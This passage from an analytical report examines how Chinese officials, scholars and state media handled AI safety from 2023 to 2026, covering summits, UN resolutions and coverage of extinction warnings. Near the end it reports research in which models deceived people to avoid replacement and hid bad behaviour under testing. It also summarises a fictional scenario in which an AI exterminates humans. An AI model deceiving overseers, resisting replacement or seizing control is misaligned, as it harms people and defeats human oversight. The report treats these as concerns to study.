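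China had little to concede in the Paris statement, which mainly promoted AI development and treated safety and trust as conditions for benefiting from it. That is close to the party's formula. Beijing may have sent a more senior delegate because the agenda had moved its way, but it also had another reason to appear at a high level, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January to worldwide attention. For India's summit in February 2026, China went back to sending a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang. He presented the Initiative and China's achievements in innovation, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026).

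### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese scholars also used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, state-backed laboratories and think tanks under the industry ministry. Unlike the British institute, which tests models and had more than 100 full-time staff, it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget in mid-2025. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad.

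The launch document is more direct about severe risks than most Chinese reporting on Bletchley. It calls for early warning of systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version keeps both adjectives. It also takes up the developing-country theme, calling on leading AI countries to help others build their capacity for AI safety. It proposes the UN as the central platform, with national safety institutes working alongside it.

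However, the name puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The official translation of Xi's 2026 speech, which contains a stronger promise of safety than the Chinese text, would fit this. But the Tsinghua institute that helped organise the launch put development first in English too, in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), so the difference looks more like inconsistent translation than a coordinated message.

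Chinese state media covered the association extensively, according to Concordia AI, although no government representative had publicly endorsed it by the spring of 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but think the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. The coverage is therefore weak evidence that the leadership shared the founders' fears.

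### Two UN resolutions

At the UN, China could set the subject itself. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. It calls for richer countries and international organisations to help developing countries benefit from AI, and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it does not bind governments. A statement by the Chinese delegation to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, gives the number of co-sponsors as 143.

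The assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March. Its aims were to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and to get help for developing countries. The Chinese resolution was entirely about the second aim. China was among the more than 120 countries that co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. The assembly adopted both by consensus, without a vote, and both applied only to non-military AI.

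People's Daily presented the July resolution as a diplomatic victory. In the column of 10 July, He Yin correctly described it as the UN's first on international cooperation for AI capacity-building, but did not mention the broader American resolution three months earlier. He Yin wrote that the "unanimous adoption" demonstrated China's "significant leadership" and proved that a "small yard, high fence" approach was against the interests of all parties. The United States had joined the consensus, so the adoption cannot show that other countries had rejected its technology controls. They had agreed on aid and access in general terms and did not have to take a position on chip exports.

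An action plan followed in September, when China and Zambia held a high-level meeting at the UN on capacity-building. The plan sets out five "visions" and ten actions by China, and covers AI infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety governance. Two weeks later, the Chinese delegation described it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons under an agenda item on emerging technologies. An obvious concern for that body is whether AI could help someone make a chemical weapon, but the delegation mentioned misuse only briefly. It spent most of its statement on the Initiative, the resolution, the plan and the participation of developing countries, in much the same language as the People's Daily column.

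### The Shanghai conferences

China also holds its own annual event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He Yin wrote in a column that the July 2024 meeting had brought together more than 1,000 leading figures and "built a broad consensus". The column lists subjects from large models to education and investment but describes no dangers from AI. Yet at the same conference Andrew Yao said that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans, and that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Because he and Gao Wen disagreed there, the consensus in the column can only have been about cooperation and development.

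At the July 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. China published a global governance action plan the same day. The plan covers infrastructure, open-source technology, data, standards and safety, and calls for capacity-building in developing countries. It also supports the UN's role, including a new scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. State media had until then presented the UN as the main channel, but a separate organisation based in Shanghai would give China more influence than it has over a UN body. Xi promoted the proposal himself that November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea.

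### Chinese influence or demand from developing countries?

The emphasis on developing countries probably serves Chinese influence. It allows state media to describe China both as a developing country and as a leading AI power. In November 2023, CGTN called China a developing country, while China Daily said Chinese institutions accounted for more than 40 per cent of the world's AI patent applications and Global Times said China accounted for 40 per cent of the world's large language models. The reports also say a great deal about developing countries, but Chinese speakers explain what those countries want. Xinhua's Bletchley dispatch, the two Global Times articles, the China Daily editorial and He Yin's July column quote no officials or experts from other developing countries.

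But the demand for AI capacity-building did not originate with China. The Bletchley declaration already included it, and Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia were among the countries represented there. Zambia has continued to work with China on capacity-building at the UN. In May 2026 the two countries' ambassadors chaired a meeting of a "Group of Friends" on the issue, attended by more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026). The UN Secretary-General's technology envoy also spoke at the meeting.

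The 143 co-sponsors are weaker evidence of support for Chinese leadership than they seem, because co-sponsoring a non-binding resolution requires almost nothing of a government and most of the assembly had also backed the American text. Governments that want training and computing power have good reason to support both texts without endorsing China's views on sovereignty or export controls. He Yin's column treats support for this aid as support for Chinese leadership.

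China is better judged by what it delivers than by what it can get other countries to sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) reports that officials and experts from 20 countries attended a capacity-building workshop at a Shanghai university in October 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told them that AI should not become a privilege of the wealthy or powerful. Workshops can teach officials to use and regulate AI, but poorer countries also need data centres, chips and electricity, which cost far more.

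## Reporting on Western warnings of human extinction

The governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm but did not warn of extinction. Scientists and technology executives went further in four public statements, three in 2023 and one in 2025, and Chinese scientists signed at least three of them. In Chinese newspapers, some reporters described the warnings as a dispute among foreigners, some editors gave space to Chinese scientists who shared the concern, and some commentators argued that the language of "existential risk" serves American companies.

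### The four statements and their Chinese signatories

At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who later attended the Bletchley summit, signed it. Several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the call, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

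The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no particular policy. The next day the news site TechNode counted three Chinese signatories: Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. Zhan and Zhang both work at Tsinghua University. The statement's own list of signatories also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

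The October 2023 statement was Chinese as well as Western. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting behind it, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed. The group wanted governments to register the most capable models and to be able to shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines. It also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The English text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) says that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text is firmer, saying that AI will (将) pose one.

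In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures but named no Chinese signatories. The signatories cited possible human extinction among the dangers, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

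Singer and colleagues credit Chinese participation in the May 2023 statement and at Bletchley with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. Yet Chinese-language searches for coverage of the four statements return mostly Western pages. Apart from one People's Daily interview, they return nothing from the central outlets People's Daily, Xinhua, Guangming Daily and CCTV. The searches may have missed coverage, especially by CCTV, whose bulletins leave little text to search. Most of the evidence therefore comes from less authoritative papers.

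### Zeng Yi's explanations in 2023

Zeng explained why he had signed the pause letter in Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai party newspaper, on 12 May 2023. He told the reporter Shen Qiusha that companies were all building large models, but few said how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months was too short to deal with those risks, though much better than no preparation, and said that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He also called current AI an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent. His examples of harm were disinformation and the use of AI in place of people who can be held responsible, and he did not mention extinction.

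Shen, who wrote the main article on the same page, was less worried than Zeng. Shen repeated the letter's questions about whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Shen then wrote that the signatories' real fear was that AI would dissolve the meaning of human existence, not that it would surpass human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with those questions. Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, saw no need for too much worry and compared AI to the car, which engineers were still making safer a century after its invention. He conceded that AI was developing unusually fast.

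Chinese people interested in AI were divided over a pause. In the week after the letter appeared, Zeng and three colleagues surveyed 566 people online for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About 33 per cent supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. But 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. The respondents were not a random sample, and Zeng had signed the letter himself, but the result is close to the party's formula.

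Zeng discussed extinction in Global Times on 4 June, five days after the one-sentence statement. His article, which his centre also published as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, described two ways AI could threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants and compete with them for resources. In the short term, a system with no understanding of life or death could make a lethal error that nobody noticed in time, or people could use it to inflame hostility or run autonomous weapons. Zeng considered the short-term danger more pressing because researchers who started now might still have time to deal with the long-term one.

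He also adapted the warnings to the party's formula, writing that both statements were meant to find a path to AI's "steady and healthy development", not to impede it. This describes the May statement fairly, but the March signatories had asked laboratories to stop training their strongest models. Zeng proposed a global AI safety committee in which every country would take part.

By November the same newspaper was reporting milder dangers. Global Times' *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023) appeared three weeks after the Ditchley statement, and none of its three experts mentioned extinction. Zeng listed disinformation, unfairness, unemployment and misuse, but mostly praised the Initiative. He mentioned the UN Security Council's July meeting on AI, but not his own briefing there. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American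 group that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him as telling the council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

Liu Wei, a specialist in human-machine interaction, was the speaker who raised the risk of losing control of AI, mainly if militaries combined it with nuclear weapons. Liu also thought AI was unlikely to surpass human intelligence with existing mathematics and designs. Brian Tse of Concordia AI mentioned a proposal by Chinese and Western scientists to spend a third of AI research funds on safety and ethical use. The Ditchley signatories had made the same demand, but Tse did not repeat their warning of existential risk. The speakers may have chosen softer language for this audience, or the editors may have cut stronger warnings.

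### A dispute among foreigners

The clearest neutral report dates from after 2025. At the end of April 2026, Huanqiu reposted an article by Zhang Jiaxin of Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, who asked in the headline whether "AI doom" was a real risk or a narrative trap. Zhang began with *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by a former OpenAI researcher, in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon to make room for solar panels and robot factories. Zhang then explained the reasoning behind such scenarios. To be dangerous, an AI needs to be more capable than people at most things and to have goals that conflict with theirs, but it does not need to be conscious. Such goals can arise because developers train models towards several aims at once and cannot fully control how a model resolves conflicts between them. The article explains the danger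 much better than Global Times did in 2023, when it used a factory-robot accident to illustrate an AI "rebellion".

Zhang gave the sceptics equal space. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, saw no especially credible way for AI to cause human extinction. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face warned that portraying AI as the technology that decides humanity's fate could shift funding and policy attention. Zhang similarly argued that harms people can already observe, such as manipulated information, biased algorithms and the use of AI in surveillance, are easily overlooked during the debate about the future. This is the clearest version of the distraction argument in these papers, though Zhang also warned against underestimating the long-term risk.

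All the experts in the article are foreign. Zhang mentioned neither the Chinese scientists who had signed extinction warnings nor China's policy, so a reader could conclude that Westerners disagree about the question and that it does not concern China.

### "Existential risk" as an American interest

In July 2025, China Daily published a mild form of this argument by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has much to gain from talking up his company's technology. But he added that leaders in other world-changing fields do not issue such existential warnings.

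Dong Ting of Tsinghua University developed the idea in the same newspaper that September, in response to a speech in Shanghai by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, about AI replacing humans. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that a threat to everyone's survival had failed to unite governments because nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest, so countries and companies compete to define it. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risks from frontier models makes US technology giants "both sources of danger and essential partners in control", while Europe's emphasis on trustworthy AI suits its experience as a regulator. Dong applied the same reasoning to China, arguing that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

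Dong's argument is the strongest of its kind in these papers because it covers China too and does not assume that a self-interested warning is false. Its division of views by country is less convincing. The American government was hardly emphasizing existential risk seven months after Vance's dismissive speech in Paris, and the phrase "global public good" also appears in the Ditchley statement, which Bengio and Russell signed.

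In June 2026, Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese society for technology and strategy, wrote in Global Times' Chinese edition that fears for human survival were absurd and that talk of lost control was a speciality of Western AI firms. The American company Anthropic had just warned that AI might begin to improve itself beyond human control, and had called for a worldwide slowdown. In the version on Huanqiu, Chen noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days earlier. He compared an AI "brake" to carbon quotas, saying that rich countries had industrialised first and then charged latecomers for the right to emit. He argued that limits on computing power or model capability would make the technology gap permanent and force poorer countries to buy from the leaders.

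The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since a limit that applies to everyone is least burdensome for those who have already reached it. But a pause on the most advanced training would first stop the leading companies, several of which are Chinese by state media's own account. The share sale gives Anthropic a motive but is little evidence of whether the danger is real. Neither Dong nor Chen mentioned that Chinese scientists, with no obvious stake in American companies, had signed the same kind of warning. Chen's dismissal also became harder to defend the following month, when Xi himself raised the risk of losing control of AI.

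### Extinction in the papers' own commentary

Warnings of extinction thus usually appear in these newspapers in articles by named experts or in quotations. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) likewise found existential concerns among an influential minority of Chinese scholars. The paper looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so it cannot show how common the concern is. In People's Daily, He Yin's columns on AI described risk only in abstract terms.

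Two early opinion pieces go against this pattern. The stronger is China Daily's unsigned *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), published on 3 April. It warned of "potential risks to human survival" and supported the pause outright: "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems." The photo caption reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

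Ten days later, Science and Technology Daily published a signed piece by Gong Qian, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023), on its English opinion page. Gong judged the letter imperfect but correct in spirit. OpenAI had said that at "some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and Gong replied that the point was now. A line in the piece about cutting-edge technology and risks to human survival is very close to one in China Daily. Gong may have borrowed it, in which case the two pieces are not fully independent evidence.

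Both articles appeared in English, in newspapers that do not represent the Central Committee. They came out before the Politburo's advice on AI in late April 2023 and six months before the Initiative. Comparable commentary from later years is hard to find. The most likely explanation is that editors had more freedom before the leadership published a position for them to repeat, but two articles are too few to establish this.

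### The People's Daily interview of January 2026

The most authoritative discussion of these warnings is an interview with Zeng on page 7 of People's Daily on 9 January 2026. Peng Fei, a staff commentator, first asked why so many prominent people had signed the October 2025 statement. Zeng replied that a superintelligence might develop a will of its own and become very hard to understand or control. He cited research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. Peng objected that societies had always learned to benefit from new technologies and avoid the harm. Zeng answered that superintelligence was unlike any earlier tool, because even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe.

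His recommendations went beyond the usual formula. He said safety had to be the "first principle" of superintelligence, and developers should not weaken safeguards to preserve a model's abilities. He doubted that the current method, training models on human feedback, would work on a superintelligence, and hoped that such a system could develop empathy and moral intuition. He thought it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from. In the same answer, he praised China for coordinating development and security and said the Initiative deserved worldwide adoption.

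China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried English excerpts from Zeng on 12 February, with a notice that the views did not necessarily represent the newspaper's. The newspaper used the same format a month later for an interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, under the headline *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). The excerpts from Zeng leave out the research on deceptive models and all of Peng's questions. In one of those questions, Peng asked how to stop blind competition from leading to loss of control, and complained that some developed countries had the accelerator "pressed to the floor". Peng, a staff commentator on the party's main newspaper, was therefore treating loss of control as a real possibility in his own words, while blaming other countries.

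The translation also changed which countries are responsible. In Chinese, Zeng said that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent reckless development. That wording leaves out China, which calls itself a developing country. The English version gives the duty to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

The interview shows that by early 2026 editors at People's Daily were willing to print an argument for slowing down, and to have one of their own commentators elicit it. But it is weak evidence of a change in the party line, because interviews rank low among party texts, Peng did not endorse Zeng's advice, and Zeng did not endorse the prohibition that had prompted the conversation. Zeng's caution also applied to superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, and he said that artificial general intelligence had broad prospects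 for use. A reader could therefore accept everything in the interview and still support China's current plans for AI.

Zeng's view on loss of control was close to the leadership's, since Xi raised the same danger in January and July. People's Daily then interviewed Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). Xue called loss of control the most concerning category of AI risk and said the world must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. He mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger again without answering. Xi had not taken up the idea of slowing down in his July speech either.
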